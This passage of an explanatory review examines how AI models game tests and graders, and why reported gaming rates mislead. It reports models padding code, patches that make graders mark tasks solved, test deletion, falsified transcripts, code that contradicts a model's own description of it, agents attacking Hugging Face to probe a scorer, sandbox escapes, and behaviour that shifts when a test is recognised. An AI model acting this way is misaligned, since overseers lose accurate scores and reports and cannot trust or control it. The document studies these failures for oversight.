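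In their experiments with web pages, for example, the model learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code when the judge received the source code and screenshots. Models in Dai and colleagues' experiment similarly added extra lines and comments to collect line rewards. The researchers then had a system click, scroll and type in the running page, and gave the judge recordings of what happened. With this reward, the code stayed about the same length and the model scored higher on test tasks. Grading run-time results therefore avoided this form of gaming, although a model might find others if it knows that a system will operate its pages.

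The paper also calls reward hacking an inevitable result of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective, but the evidence doesn't show that it is inevitable. Skalse and colleagues, whom it cites, showed only what could happen, and Zhang found no measurable growth in false positives during training. A developer who can't rule out an exploit that works on many tasks still has good reason to follow the paper's main advice to keep inspecting what earns the reward and to update the grader.

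### Graders that trust the code they grade

A model can sometimes pass without fitting its program to any test, because the program can influence the grader. Wang and colleagues describe such a flaw in SWE-bench. The grader applies the model's patch to the project inside a container (an isolated environment), runs the tests there, and reads the results from the same container. Before running the tests, it restores the test files that the developers changed in their own fix, so a patch gains nothing by editing those. But it leaves in place other files that the patch added, and one of these can change the results the testing tool reports. The researchers built a patch that makes almost every task appear solved without fixing anything.

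GenProg's tests for PHP had a similar flaw, because they ran on the patched version of PHP. More test inputs would not have helped in either case. The result has to come from somewhere the patch can't affect, as Zeng and colleagues ensured for Terminal-Bench. This is easier for tasks that produce output files than for ordinary unit tests, which usually run in the same process as the code they check.

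The same researchers built BenchJack, a system that audits benchmarks by trying to cheat on them. It found working exploits in all ten benchmarks they chose, and on nine of them it got a nearly perfect score without solving any tasks. In some, the answers were available to the agent. In others, the grader ran code the agent supplied, or accepted any answer containing certain words.

At least one published score, the 81.4% on SWE-bench claimed for a model called IQuest-Coder-V1, depended partly on such a flaw. According to Wang and colleagues, the model copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the repositories' histories. Counting those answers as failures would lower the score to about 61%, although the model might have solved some of those problems without copying.

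Agents may also attack other systems to learn about a grader. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated, had communicated on a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the answers the scorer expected, but they assumed it would also read the record of each run and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. The attack therefore seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the scorer worked, not at stealing answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents were trying to get around. METR had incomplete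 data and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read the very long transcripts. It also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

### Cases without a rate

Many reports show that gaming happened but not how often. *What Liquid AI's test-cheating model means for you* (Owen, 2026) relays an October 2026 news report that the developer Liquid AI caught one of its models gaming coding tests. One such case could come from ten runs or ten million. Even METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which compares the model's cheating rate with those of other models, doesn't give the rate itself.

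Reports from everyday use also don't show how often gaming happens. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks), reports that Claude Mythos Preview deleted failing tests instead of fixing them. To calculate a rate, Anthropic would also have to count the sessions in which a test failed and the model did not delete it.

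Developers who report rates of gaming rarely measure them on a sample of ordinary use. According to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, about 24% of training episodes in certain coding environments showed hidden awareness of being graded, and 6% were actively exploitative. These environments had a high risk of gaming, so the rate across all of training was probably lower.

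Anthropic's April card also gives results for impossible coding problems. Mythos Preview gamed 37.5% of them with no special instruction and 20.0% when told not to, compared with 45.0% and 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. All four figures are multiples of 2.5%, so each may be based on as few as 40 attempts. If so, the difference between the models without the instruction would be three attempts.

Gaming rates from different tests are hard to compare, even for the same model. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 gamed 4.1% of runs in a test by the security company Gray Swan. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports a rate of 11% for the model on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety. On a third, unfinished benchmark, the rate was about 30%. The tests differ in their tasks and in what they count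 as cheating, so none of these figures is the model's general rate of gaming.

### Cases that nobody catches

Every reported rate counts only the gaming that somebody detected. Suppose one model games the tests in 10% of its runs and its developer catches 80% of those cases, while another games them in 20% of its runs and its developer catches 30%. The reported rates are 8% and 6%, so the model that games the tests twice as often appears to game them less.

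A model's account of its work can make cheating harder to detect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a researcher writing as peralice (2026) ran the unfinished benchmark on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and at first found almost no cheating in most environments. The automatic graders had flagged some runs, but these looked like false alarms because the model's descriptions of its solutions were acceptable. On closer inspection, the code used different numbers from the descriptions, which changed what the solutions did.

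Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In one environment with an obvious shortcut, peralice added a line to the prompt saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is real, a low cheating rate in an obvious test is weak evidence of how the model behaves when it sees no sign of one.

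Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a model from other systems. Most could be solved only by getting out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict.

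The company also examined the model's internal activity in its behavioral audits. In 43% of transcripts, a judge found that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice the model made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the system card barely estimates how much this awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how much of the drop from 39% to 3.1% would carry over to real use.

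### Who decides what to publish

Developers control most of the evidence. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR says both sides understood the approval as a check for confidential information, and that METR changed no conclusions because of it. But METR also says OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, so the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

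A developer that looks hard for gaming and publishes what it finds can appear worse than one that does neither. METR took the visible misbehavior of GPT-5.6 Sol as a somewhat reassuring sign about OpenAI's practices, because OpenAI had detected incidents and shared them. OpenAI had also not trained the model on its written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on the model to hide its intentions. METR would be more worried in one respect if future models showed much less misbehavior, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It argues that ruling this out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary evaluation before release doesn't provide.
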